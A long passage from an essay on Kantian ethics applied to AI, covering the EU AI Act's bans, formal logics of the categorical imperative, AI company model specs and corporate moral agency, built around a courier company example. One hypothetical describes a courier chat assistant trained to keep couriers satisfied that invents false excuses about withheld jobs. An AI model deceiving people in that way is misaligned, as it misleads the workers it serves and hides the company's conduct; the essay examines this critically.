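| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personality over time leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | No |
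| Fake intimate images | The system makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent | No |

The bans are narrower than the passage on dignity. Many companies sift and sort job applicants with AI, which the Act allows under conditions. The requirement of significant harm also leaves out many wrongs that a Kantian would condemn. A companion app that keeps someone online for another minute by promising to say "one more thing" manipulates her, but losing a minute is not significant harm. The courier company's hidden limit of 39 deliveries is more serious, because couriers take late, badly paid trips for a bonus they will never get. A regulator would still have to show that this loss is significant, whereas on Kleingeld's account the deception is enough to make the limit wrong.

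Article 5 is stricter than Kant's ban in another respect. A system that has the effect of distorting behaviour breaks the rule on vulnerability even if nobody intended that effect. If the courier company's system learned by itself to make its worst offers to couriers in extreme poverty, the managers could not escape the ban by saying they never had such a policy. The company would also risk breaking the ban on social scoring if it sold couriers' reliability ratings to landlords who used them to turn tenants away.

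The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the fourth ban in July, together with a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that a company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

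Article 5 comes closest to an actual consent account in its ban on fake intimate images. The depicted person's consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and developers of apps meant for such images should have a reliable way to collect it. Without consent, the ban applies whether or not the image harms anyone. The recitals, which explain the law's reasons, leave room for doctors to treat a patient who cannot consent in an emergency.

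Yet the European Parliament and Council also defend the new bans as a proportionate interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They weighed the interests on both sides, then set a rule that companies may not override by weighing those interests again. The 2006 judgment did not allow even the legislature to do such weighing.

### Kantian language and actual mechanisms

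In *Between Duty and Discipline*, Hasib and Eko (2026) compared the Act with *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body. They read both texts line by line and sorted passages under two headings. The first was Kantian ethics, including dignity, duty and transparency. The second was "techno-governmentality", a term they adapt from the French philosopher Michel Foucault for governing populations through surveillance, classification and estimates of risk.

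Hasib and Eko found Kantian language in both the EU AI Act and the UN report. The Act describes AI as a tool that should serve people, bans manipulation and requires companies to label deepfakes. The UN report rejects automated decisions to kill. But both documents rely mostly on administrative mechanisms. The Act states that live facial recognition in public can make people feel constantly watched, but still lets the police use it under certain conditions. It also lets many providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The UN report, which isn't binding, relies on coordination between countries. Hasib and Eko conclude that both documents often put administrative control ahead of dignity, and they want the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable.

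Their method can show that both kinds of language are present, but not which has more influence. They also put too much weight on the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to regulate its single market, which they think turns rights into conditions for selling products. The new ban on intimate images has the same legal basis but still makes a person's consent decisive.

However, the details of that ban partly support them. A general-purpose image generator that could foreseeably make such images is legal if its provider has taken reasonable and adequate safeguards, and measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse can qualify. For these providers, the flat prohibition becomes a duty to manage risk. A Kantian need not object, because a provider that takes real care to prevent abuse does not act on the abuser's maxim.

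Hasib and Eko also argue that strict Kantian duties become impossible to fulfil when systems learn beyond their programmers' control, because nobody can clearly take the blame. This goes too far, because somebody decides to release a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and Kantians can judge that decision.

### What a prohibition gains and loses

A legal prohibition is harder to argue around than a question a team asks itself. When the courier company's managers apply the universal-law test, they choose the wording of their own maxim, but under Article 5 a regulator can examine what the system does, and a good cause is no defence. The Zurich researchers argued that the benefits of their Reddit experiment outweighed the risks, and a team judging its own work can always make that argument. A prohibition also gives a junior engineer something to cite when her manager wants a deceptive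 feature.

A list of bans covers only what its drafters thought of and could agree on, and changing Article 5 takes new legislation. When the European Commission consulted member states in 2025, most saw no need to amend the list. A year later, the EU had to add a ban on fake intimate images because apps that make them had spread. A design team that asks whether the person in the picture has agreed could have rejected such an app at the start. Nobody knows yet how well the bans work, because the rules on enforcing them have applied only since August 2026.

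Prohibitions can also be too rigid. The Platform Work Directive, for example, rules out automatic suspension even when a courier has threatened a customer. Legislators can avoid this by adding conditions such as "significant harm", but companies can argue over every condition, and the rule loses some of the clarity that made it useful.

The two approaches can work together. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) proposes that organisations first exclude any use of AI that fails minimum standards of rights, and only then compare the benefits of the remaining options. The proposal is untested, but it applies the ban before any weighing of benefits, as Kant would. Its effect depends largely on what the organisation excludes at the first stage. If the courier company excludes only what Article 5 forbids, its secret pay offers may well reach the second stage,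 where the savings count in their favour.

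## Building Kantian tests into an AI system

Under Ahn's proposal, people exclude forbidden uses of AI before a project begins. But the courier company's system makes thousands of decisions on a Friday evening, and no team can check each of them first. Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical reasoning into computers, therefore want AI systems to apply Kant's principles themselves. This requires stating the principles precisely enough for a program to apply them.

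### The Formula of Humanity as a causal model

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) turned the Formula of Humanity into a formal test. They wanted to show that a version of Kant's idea could help artificial agents such as care robots and self-driving cars judge actions, and were not trying to interpret Kant correctly. In their version, an action may treat someone as a means only if its goals also benefit that person.

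Their program starts from a model of the situation, which has eight parts:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A | The actions available |
| B | Background facts that the agent does not control |
| C | Possible consequences |
| F | Equations stating what brings about each consequence |
| G | The goals of each action |
| P | The people who count morally, including the agent |
| K | Which actions and consequences affect which people, for better (+) or worse (−) |
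| W | The concrete situations, in each of which the agent takes exactly one action |

Lindner and Bentzen offer a narrow and a broad definition of treating someone as a means and leave the choice to whoever builds the model. In the definitions, a is the action and g is a goal. "y ⇝ z" means that y is a "but-for" cause of z, so both happen and z would not have happened without y. "v ▷ p" means that v affects person p, with ▷₊ for a good effect and ▷₋ for a bad one.

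| Definition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Means, narrow | ∃v ((a ⇝ v ∧ v ▷ p) ∧ ∃g (v ⇝ g ∧ Goal(g))) | The action causes something that affects the person and is needed for a goal |
| Means, broad | ∃v (a ⇝ v ∧ v ▷ p) | The action causes something that affects the person |
| End | ∃g (Goal(g) ∧ g ▷₊ p) ∧ ∀g (Goal(g) → ¬(g ▷₋ p)) | At least one goal is good for the person, and no goal is bad for them |
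| Permitted | ∀p (Means(p) → End(p)) | The action treats everyone whom it treats as a means as an end too |

The two definitions of a means differ on side effects. Suppose someone diverts a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one. On the narrow definition, this does not treat the one person as a means, because the five would still be safe if he somehow survived. On the broad definition it does, because the diversion kills him and the goal of saving the five does not benefit him.

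On both definitions, the program forbids Kant's false promise, because the borrower's goal of keeping the money is bad for the lender. It also forbids some actions that hurt nobody. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, he treats Alice as a means to Celia's happiness, and the program allows the gift only if Alice's happiness is also one of his goals. Similarly, the driver's earnings must be one of a taxi passenger's goals. This seems to ask more than Kant did, since his homeowner may presumably care only about getting a house, as long as he and the mason agree on the terms.

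### Sending a courier into a storm

Suppose a storm hits the city on a Friday evening. The courier company's system can send a courier out now, so that a meal arrives on time, or wait an hour. A team could describe the decision like this:

- A = {send, wait}
- B = {storm}
- C = {ride, danger, onTime, fee}
- F = {ride := send, danger := ride ∧ storm, onTime := ride, fee := ride}
- G: the goal of sending is {onTime}
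- P = {courier, customer, manager}, with the manager as the agent
- K = {(danger, courier, −), (fee, courier, +), (onTime, customer, +)}
- W: there is a storm, and the system sends the courier

Under the narrow definition, the program checks whether anything that affects the courier is needed to deliver the meal on time. Her fee is not needed, and neither is the danger, because the meal would arrive on time even if the storm missed her. The company therefore does not treat her as a means, and the program allows the trip. Under the broad definition, the company treats her as a means because sending her puts her in danger. The only goal is a punctual meal, which benefits the customer but not her, so the program forbids the trip.

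These verdicts change with small changes to the model:

| What the team writes down | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| The model above | Allows the trip | Forbids it |
| The ride itself also affects the courier, because it tires her | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| The ride tires her, and her fee is a second goal | Allows it | Allows it |
| The ride tires her and only punctuality is a goal, but the company sends two couriers with the same order | Allows it | Forbids it |

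The last row shows a limitation that Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge. The but-for test misses causes when either of two would have been enough on its own. If one of the two couriers turned back, the other would still deliver the meal, so neither is a but-for cause of the delivery.

If the team takes the storm out of the model, none of the eight verdicts changes. Under the broad definition, paying a courier makes her a means just as endangering her does, so the program would also forbid an ordinary delivery in sunshine unless her fee was a goal. If her fee is a goal, the program allows the delivery in any weather, because only the goals determine whether someone is an end, and nobody aims to endanger her.

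Consent makes no difference either, because the definitions of a means and an end would ignore the courier's agreement even if the team added it to the equations as a condition for the ride. On Kleingeld's account, the main questions would be whether the courier knew about the storm and could refuse the trip without penalty.

To cover the duty to help others, Lindner and Bentzen add the principle that an agent should choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. Under this principle, a bystander should rescue a drowning woman, which is the right result. But suppose the company lists the courier's fee as a goal of sending her, and her safety as the goal of waiting. Sending her benefits both the customer and the courier, while waiting benefits only the courier. The company should therefore send her into the storm, because the principle considers only how many people benefit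 and not how much each has at stake.

Olson criticises Lindner and Bentzen for basing moral verdicts on an informal, subjective notion of who is affected. The storm case supports this criticism, since the verdict depended on whether somebody recorded that cycling is tiring. The program can still help a team, because the team has to write down its goals and everyone the action affects. Lindner and Bentzen also suggest using it to help people discuss difficult cases.

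### Universal law in a theorem prover

Computer versions of the Formula of Universal Law have the same difficulty with descriptions. Singh built one in Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs and checks them, by adding the formula as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. It is effective if the goal comes about when a person adopts the maxim and not otherwise. The axiom follows Korsgaard's practical reading of the formula and prohibits any maxim that stops being effective once everyone adopts it.

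The program can prove that lying is wrong only after Singh supplies two facts: a lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, and nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it. It classifies joking as permissible, because a joke can amuse people who do not believe it.

Singh also tested the lie to the murderer at the door. Korsgaard argues that you may lie to a murderer who conceals his plans, because he is himself deceiving you. Singh gave the program several assumptions based on this argument, and it found the lie permissible. Singh notes that the proof uses none of the assumptions about who believes whom, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The program therefore reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without using her reasons. In logics as expressive as these, no program can always establish that there is no contradiction, so a verdict of "permitted" may mean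 only that the search didn't find one.

Singh wrote eight tests to compare versions, such as whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit violence as well as lying. Singh's version passed all eight, an earlier one by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without any Kantian axiom passed none. Because Singh also used these tests while developing the program, the perfect score shows that it does what its designer intended but doesn't show that it would do well on unfamiliar cases. Singh also found that the formula produces inconsistencies unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as eating breakfast when one eats breakfast.

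Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic also uses the practical reading. In its main example, Karli wants money for travel and considers falsely promising to repay Jan. The logic combines her will to act on this maxim with her will that everyone who wants travel money makes false promises. She then wills both that her false promise gets her money and that no false promise gets anyone money, and this contradiction makes her maxim impermissible.

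Unlike Singh's program, Olson's logic separates contradictions in conception from contradictions in the will. Its proof that never helping anyone is wrong relies on the facts that everyone needs some help to stay alive and that only a living person can will anything.

| System | Forbids | Allows | Cannot deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and Bentzen | Suicide to escape pain, false promises, flowers given only to please someone else | Amputating one's leg to survive | Neglecting one's talents |
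| Singh | Lying, killing | Joking, lying to a murderer who hides his plans | Maxims padded with irrelevant circumstances |
| Olson | False promises, murdering a rival for a job, never helping anyone | Surgery on a willing patient | Maxims that misdescribe the action |

Olson's background facts are crude. One is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever breaks one. Taken literally, this implies that nobody believes such promises, since people do sometimes break them. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic would need ways to express "few" and "most".

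Neither system would stop the courier company from sending someone into a storm. Singh's program can include the storm among the circumstances, but it uses the practical reading, which finds no contradiction in this policy. Olson's maxims contain only an action and a purpose, so the team might write "send a courier out so that the meal arrives on time", which leaves out the storm.

Both systems need somebody to write the maxim. In 2022, Singh called turning real situations into this form an open problem and imagined a component that would do it automatically. Language models can now write these translations, but a choice remains between several true descriptions of the same situation. Olson points out that someone could truthfully describe a murder as destroying a collection of cells, and that the maxim might then pass the test.

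### Principles from ethics, facts from observation

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose dividing the work between logic and machine learning. They warn against teaching machines right and wrong only from people's behaviour, because people are often prejudiced. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users to post racist remarks. They also argue that facts about what people do cannot establish what anyone ought to do. Their principles therefore come from moral philosophy, and the machine uses observation only to check whether an action meets them.

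They evaluate what they call an action plan, which combines an action with the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. Their generalisation principle, which has its roots in the Formula of Universal Law, allows a plan only if this is true:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here C stands for the reasons, A for the action and a for the agent. P means "it is possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could act this way for these reasons while the reasons still applied to the agent. Suppose I steal a watch because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for these reasons, shops would improve their security and I could no longer get away with it. Whether shops would do this is a question of fact, which the designers could answer by surveying shop owners.

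The autonomy principle, which is rooted in the Formula of Humanity, rules out plans that the agent must believe will conflict with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person gives informed consent. If I pull you out of the way of a car you have not seen, I don't violate your autonomy, because you meant to cross only if no cars were coming. Among the plans that pass both principles, a utilitarian principle then selects the one that does the most good.

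Their driving example shows how little the autonomy principle excludes. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. The driver may brake hard and risk being hit from behind, because she can rationally believe that the other driver will manage to stop, even if that is improbable. By the same reasoning, the courier company could send its courier into the storm, since a manager can rationally believe that the courier will get through unhurt. The generalisation principle would not stop the company either. Only the utilitarian principle would, because waiting does more good overall, so the courier's protection would depend on the kind of weighing that Kant's ban was meant to exclude.

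### Whether a machine can recognise mere use

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, criticises this proposal for leaving out the ban on using people merely as a means. In one example, buyers of self-driving cars sign a contract that keeps them locked in the car unless their next activity would do the most good. All three principles allow this because the buyers agree, everyone could sign such a contract, and it maximises benefits. In another, everyone agrees that a car about to crash may veer into a pedestrian if that saves more people inside the car. McDonald thinks both arrangements are wrong because they treat people merely as a means.

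McDonald argues that the Formula of Humanity would deal with these cases but that machines cannot apply it. They would have to recognise who is a person and distinguish treating someone as a means from treating them merely as a means. This takes "ethical insight", which does not follow from descriptive facts. Even a neural network that perfectly distinguished humans from other objects would lack the moral concept of a person, which philosophers define in conflicting ways.

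Some of McDonald's other doubts are out of date. In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that an AI system could imagine a world in which everyone acted on the same plan, but current language models do this easily. The doubt about insight is harder to settle, because a system may talk fluently about persons without having any insight.

However, how much insight a machine needs depends on which account of mere use it applies. Korsgaard's test is whether a scheme depends on people's ignorance or powerlessness, which is mostly a question of fact that a capable model could answer. To apply Kleingeld's account, a machine would need to know whether the managers would stop if couriers refused. Like a human reviewer, it could learn this only from the managers' records or behaviour.

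McDonald's example of the veering car also suggests that the difficulty is not unique to machines. On Kerstein's definition, the car does not use the pedestrian, because the people inside would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. McDonald concedes that one could instead describe the wrong as failing to recognise the pedestrian's value as an end. If philosophers classify the same crash differently, a machine's failure to settle on one classification is not evidence that it lacks insight.

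Another of McDonald's objections comes from Thomas Powers, who argued in an early paper on Kantian machines that moral principles often hold in general but have exceptions, so a machine would need a logic in which new information can cancel earlier conclusions. Hooker (2024) replies that such a logic is unnecessary if exceptions are judgements about context, because the agent's reasons already include the context. This answers the technical objection, but somebody must still decide which parts of the context to include.

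### Alignment without moral agency

A more basic objection is that Kant's ethics applies only to moral agents, and no AI system is one. Sanwoolu agrees that AI systems are not moral agents. Kant's agents give themselves the moral law and can act out of respect for it, whereas an AI system's conduct comes from its programming and training data. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves conclude that duty ethics cannot apply to such systems at all. Sanwoolu disagrees and proposes that people treat AI as morally constrained but not morally accountable.

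Sanwoolu compares AI to a young child who tells the truth because a parent has forbidden lying, without yet understanding why lying is wrong. The comparison is useful because it separates a standard for conduct from blame for breaking it, and a company needs only the standard. Kant's distinction between acts that agree with duty and acts done from duty supports this. His merchant charges fair prices without earning moral credit, and software can likewise act as duty requires without earning any.

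Sanwoolu recommends the Formula of Universal Law, partly because the other formulas make demands about rationality and will that AI systems cannot meet. This is not a good reason to avoid the Formula of Humanity, because the people it protects need a rational will and the AI system does not. The courier company can require its system not to deceive couriers without believing that the system has a will.

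Sanwoolu answers the problem of description by arguing that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can perform the function of practical judgement. A transformer weighs each word in relation to the others, so it can tell the "lies" in "speak no lies" from the "lies" in "he lies down". Sanwoolu suggests that picking out the morally relevant facts of a situation is a similar ability. But people who understand both sentences often miss what matters morally, so the argument needs evidence from moral cases.

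Sanwoolu's evidence is a 2024 conversation with Gemini, Google's AI model, about a man called Harry who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini proposed the maxim of using an inefficient oven despite the waste, and rejected it because resources would run out if everyone wasted them. Sanwoolu notes that Gemini mostly listed bad consequences, whereas a Kantian would have looked for a contradiction in Harry's will. Asked for other maxims, Gemini suggested three. One failed, one about being unable to afford a better oven might pass or fail, and one about using the inefficient oven just this once while working towards something better would probably pass.

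Sanwoolu rightly takes the mention of poverty as a sign that the model can respond to morally relevant facts. The conversation also clearly shows the tailoring problem, because whether Harry's act was right or wrong depended on which of four sentences described it. Current models are far more capable than the one Sanwoolu used, but they still could not tell which sentence was Harry's maxim. Only Harry could say, and he might choose the one that made him look better.

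### Who wrongs the person when a product deceives

Suppose the courier company gives its couriers a chat assistant. A courier has made 39 deliveries, the hidden limit that keeps her from reaching the bonus, and asks why she is getting no more jobs. The assistant falsely replies that there are few orders that evening.

If the managers told the assistant to give this answer, they wrong her just as they would by sending her the same lie in a letter. Engineers who knowingly set the assistant up to give it wrong her too. The assistant is their instrument, and nobody needs to blame it, because people can take the consequences seriously without treating software as the wrongdoer, as they do in Sanwoolu's example of banking software that overpays a customer.

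Perhaps nobody gave such an instruction, and the company only trained the assistant to keep couriers satisfied, which invented excuses turned out to do. Then no person had a maxim of deceiving this courier, and neither did the assistant if it is not a moral agent. She was still misled, and the people responsible are those who chose to reward satisfaction without checking whether the answers were true. At this stage they are guilty of indifference, like Kleingeld's careless mine owner. Once a manager reads the conversations and leaves the assistant running because it prevents complaints, the deception becomes the manager's policy.

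Kim and colleagues simplify this by naming the designer of the software as the agent whose plan the principles judge. That works for a car whose maker writes the driving rules. It works less well for a courier company that rents a general-purpose model from another firm, whose engineers have never heard of the 40-delivery bonus. The developer is responsible for how readily the model lies on request, and the courier company for what it asks the model to do and whether it checks the results. (Whether the firm itself does wrong, or only its members, is a separate dispute.)

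Olson and others in machine ethics hope to build artificial moral agents. If they succeeded, the assistant might share the blame, but the managers would be no less to blame. An employer who hires a salesman because he lies well is responsible for the lies, although the salesman is too.

### Rules that AI companies write for their models

Companies that develop general-purpose models publish documents describing how the models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that an honest and transparent model tells the truth about what it knows, what it does and what it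 is unsure about. A model supports human agency by helping people understand things, make their own choices and act on them.

The assistant's false excuse would break the rule on honesty. A companion app that answers a goodbye by promising "one more thing" might not be lying, but the message would be hard to reconcile with the value of human agency, since most people who replied to such messages still wanted to leave.

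The Spec also sets out a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. This matches the division of responsibility in the courier case fairly well, with the courier company as the developer.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes the character the company wants Claude to have, that of "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" with high standards of honesty. In the January 2026 version, the company tells Claude basically never to lie to or deceive the people it deals with, even with white lies, and not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does for their users but may not turn it against them.

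That last rule comes closest to the subject of using people. It resembles the conclusion that a company may use its customers but may not deceive or manipulate them, although Anthropic reaches it by describing good character and trustworthy conduct rather than by asking what people could consent to.

Anthropic also says that it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules and decision procedures because judgement can adapt to new situations, although it is less predictable and transparent. The company therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls "hard constraints", for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Lindner and Bentzen, Singh and Olson chose the opposite approach. Isabelle can list every fact that a proof relied on, which nobody can do for a language model's judgement, but a language model asked about the storm would be unlikely to overlook the weather.

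These documents describe what the companies want, which is not always what their models do. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

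The courier company could easily produce a difficult case. It might tell its assistant not to discuss how the system sets pay, an ordinary business instruction. If a courier then asked whether a colleague gets more for the same trip, the assistant could truthfully reply that it cannot talk about pay. The pay system, which is separate software that neither document covers, would go on offering her $4.

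## Whether a firm can have Kantian duties

If the courier company's software has no duties of its own, the couriers cheated through it must have a complaint against someone else, perhaps the people who built and run it or perhaps the company. Kant's tests apply to the maxims an agent holds, so they apply to the company only if a firm can hold a maxim. Bowie and others who apply Kant to business have mostly assumed that it can, but many philosophers doubt it.

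### A bonus that nobody meant to withhold

When managers plan to withhold the 40-delivery bonus, the policy is clearly theirs. Suppose instead that an operations manager tells her staff to cut the cost of each delivery by 5 per cent. An engineer retrains the model that offers jobs to couriers so that it keeps down total spending, including bonuses. A lawyer approves the bonus announcement without asking how the model will treat the bonus. The model learns that a 40th delivery is very expensive, and it stops offering jobs to couriers who have made 39.

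The couriers lose what they would have lost under a deliberate scheme, but nobody made a promise intending to break it. The manager wanted lower costs, the engineer wanted a model that met its target, and the lawyer wanted to get the announcement out by Friday.

### Altman's dilemma

Altman (2007), in *The decomposition of the corporate body*, argues that Kant's ethics cannot hold the company itself responsible, either here or in the deliberate case. The argument has five steps:

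1. The moral law constrains only agents who have inclinations and can reason, and it judges them by their maxims.
2. A business has no inclinations and cannot reason.
3. Its policies work like laws. They can encourage or discourage actions, but they cannot determine anyone's maxim.
4. There is no collective intention beyond the intentions of the individuals who act as members of the business.
5. The business itself therefore has no moral obligations.

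The courier company illustrates the third step. If it pays extra for deliveries in the rain, one courier may ride for the money and another because a regular customer cannot leave her flat. They act on different maxims under the same policy, just as one person may obey the law against theft out of honesty and another out of fear of prison.

Altman concludes that business ethicists must either apply the categorical imperative to particular businesspeople and give up the idea that a firm is responsible, or judge firms by some other moral theory. Bureaucracies spread responsibility so widely that collective responsibility is a very useful idea for explaining what goes wrong in them. Altman therefore thinks that business ethicists may have to abandon Kant.

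However, the usefulness of a collective wrongdoer is a weak reason to believe that one exists. Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, complain that much scholarship invokes corporate moral agency to serve ideological ends that its authors already favour. If the courier company cannot do wrong, the lack of anyone else to blame does not change that.

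Altman's claim about inclinations matters less than it seems. MacArthur (2019) points out in *Kantian Group Agency* that Kant regards God as a moral agent with no sensible nature. The moral law does not constrain God, because he is never tempted, but the prospect of profit can draw a firm away from its duty much as inclination draws a person. Altman also objects that firms with Kant's duties would have a duty not to commit suicide, although there is nothing wrong with a firm dissolving itself. MacArthur replies that Kant thinks people owe this duty to themselves as animal beings, and a firm is not an animal.

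Even if Altman is right about both policies and intentions, there may be a third option, because people can judge a law without asking what its maxim is. In an essay of 1793, Kant calls a law unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. He meant this test for the laws of states, but a team could apply it to an employer's rules. Couriers could not possibly agree to a rule that offers them a bonus and makes it unreachable. The test would therefore condemn the limit of 39 deliveries whether or not anyone intended it, though it would not identify who had wronged the couriers.

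### Judging each person's part

The business ethicist Tobey Scharding accepts that firms cannot be held responsible under Kant's ethics, but she doesn't see this as a reason to reject his ethics. As Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues summarise her argument in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, responsibility is inalienable from a Kantian perspective, so people cannot pass theirs on to the organisation they work for. She concludes that business ethicists should stop trying to blame firms and instead judge the people in them.

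Scharding proposes breaking a business decision down into each individual's contribution, then combining these into a maxim that fits the context and can be put to Kant's tests. She applies this to Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. She recommends looking at how the values of the workplace shaped each person's decisions instead of asking whether the bank was responsible.

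In the bonus case, the rebuilt maxims might look like this:

| Person | Maxim | If everyone followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | "When costs are too high, I will set a target without asking how my staff will meet it, to satisfy the board" | She would have to will that her own superiors set targets without caring what happens to her |
| Engineer | "When a model meets its target, I will release it without checking how, to finish on time" | She would have to trust her money and safety to models that nobody had checked |
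| Lawyer | "When a colleague wants to announce a promise, I will approve it without asking whether the company will keep it, to save time" | A lawyer's approval would no longer reassure anyone, so there would be no point in giving it |

All three maxims arguably fail the universal-law test, the lawyer's in conception and the others in the will. This is a better result than Altman's dilemma might suggest, since everyone involved is at fault under Kant's tests. But they are at fault only for carelessness, since no one in the table made a false promise, although the couriers worked late at night for a bonus they could not get.

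The engineer's maxim fails the test because it includes the words "without checking how", which she would probably leave out if she wrote it herself. She might also have a good excuse. Suppose she reasonably believed that a testing team would check the effects on couriers, the testing team believed that the lawyer had checked them, and the lawyer believed that the engineer had. Then each of them acted on a policy of relying on a competent colleague, which passes the test, and the couriers still lost their bonuses.

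Mansell and colleagues describe a similar problem discussed by the philosopher Stephanie Collins. A vast area of the North Pacific is full of plastic waste, and each individual's contribution is negligible. Collins accepts that there will be "collective responsibility gaps", in which people cannot assign the blame they would like to. She does not think these gaps are a sufficient reason to reject collective responsibility, because some kinds of responsibility can belong to some kinds of group.

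### Companies as agents

Most arguments that a firm can be such a group start from the American philosopher Peter French's defence of the idea in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). French relies on what he calls a firm's internal decision structure, which *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (Strudler, 2023) describes as a chart of who does what in the firm and a statement of its basic policies. When an employee follows the firm's procedures and carries out its policy, French regards the act as the firm's own and as intentional. If an engineer sabotages the app out of spite, the act is hers alone.

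LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, quotes French as wanting to treat corporations as full members of the moral community, with the same standing as human beings. French and the philosopher Patricia Werhane also held that a firm's responsibility sometimes cannot be divided among individuals, even in principle. Garrett (1989) explains that this view is politically attractive because it would give critics of business a legitimate target for their outrage and let defenders of business insist that the individual managers were innocent.

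On French's account, releasing the cost-cutting model is the courier company's act, because cutting costs is its policy and the engineer followed its procedures. It is harder to say that the company intentionally withheld the bonuses. Software withheld them, not an employee, and an act can be intentional under one description but not another. A man who means to switch on a light may wake his neighbour without meaning to. Similarly, the company may have meant to release a cost-cutting model without meaning to cheat anyone.

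French's account also explains little about how a firm could have specifically Kantian duties, which require an agent to act on principle. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that firms can act on principle even though they have no phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it feels like to be a firm. She argues that firms can meet three increasingly demanding standards for a Kantian moral agent.

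| Hess's standard | How the courier company might meet it |
|---|---|
| Acting on principles that everyone could follow, and treating humanity as an end in itself | It refuses to run any bonus scheme whose rules couriers do not know |
| Giving such principles to itself, treating its own "humanity" as an end, and acting out of respect for the moral law | It adopts this rule before any regulator requires it, and keeps to it when breaking it would be cheaper |
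| Drawing, where necessary, on information and insights that come from empathy | A dispatcher who used to deliver meals explains what it is like to wait all evening for a 40th job, and the managers change the design |

Under the most demanding standard, the company does not have to feel anything itself, because the dispatcher does. A critic could reply that the dispatcher empathises and the company only uses her report. Hess's argument requires the company's response to be more than the sum of what its staff think and feel. Otherwise the company meets the standards only in the sense that its staff meet them.

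### How a group can hold a maxim

MacArthur tries to show where a firm's own maxim would come from. Kant held that an incentive, such as the prospect of money, moves a free agent to act only if the agent adopts it into a maxim. MacArthur argues that members of a group can do this together by discussing what the group has reason to do, which differs from what each has reason to do as an individual, and settling on a "group maxim". If the members of a department decide that it will make a formal objection, each has a reason not to disown the objection when the administration asks. The group's maxim therefore shapes its members' maxims, which is roughly the reverse of Altman's picture.

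Kant offers some support for this. He wrote that states can adopt maxims, make promises and wrong one another, and he forbade the state to punish a criminal merely as a means to somebody's good. But a state, unlike a company, may use force to uphold people's rights, and MacArthur accepts that this makes it a unique kind of group agent.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues more formally that a group's decisions need not match those of its members. Suppose the courier company's three directors are considering a deliberate limit of 39 deliveries. They agree to adopt it if it is legal, couriers will put up with it and it saves money, and they settle each question by majority vote.

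| | Is it legal? | Will couriers put up with it? | Will it save money? | Should the company adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the agreed procedure |

Every director thinks the company should not adopt the limit, yet their procedure leads the company to adopt it. Pettit concludes that such beliefs and aims must belong to the group, since they cannot be worked out from what the members separately believe.

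The example counts against the idea that a company's policy is always the policy of someone in it, but it is weaker evidence that nobody in the company is answerable. Each director agreed to the procedure, saw the result and let it stand, so Scharding could test each director's maxim, "I will go along with whatever the votes produce, even if we all think it is wrong." The directors could also have protected the couriers by voting directly on the limit before adopting it.

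MacArthur's account helps only partly when nobody intended the limit. The managers discussed a 5 per cent cut in costs, not a limit of 39 deliveries, so their group maxim was something like "reduce the cost of each delivery, whoever bears it". Scharding's method revealed the same indifference in the manager. Treating the company as an agent does not turn carelessness into a false promise, but it does let us blame the company for how the parts fitted together, which was no individual's job. The group had no excuse for dividing the work so badly, even if the engineer, the lawyer and the testing team each had a good one.

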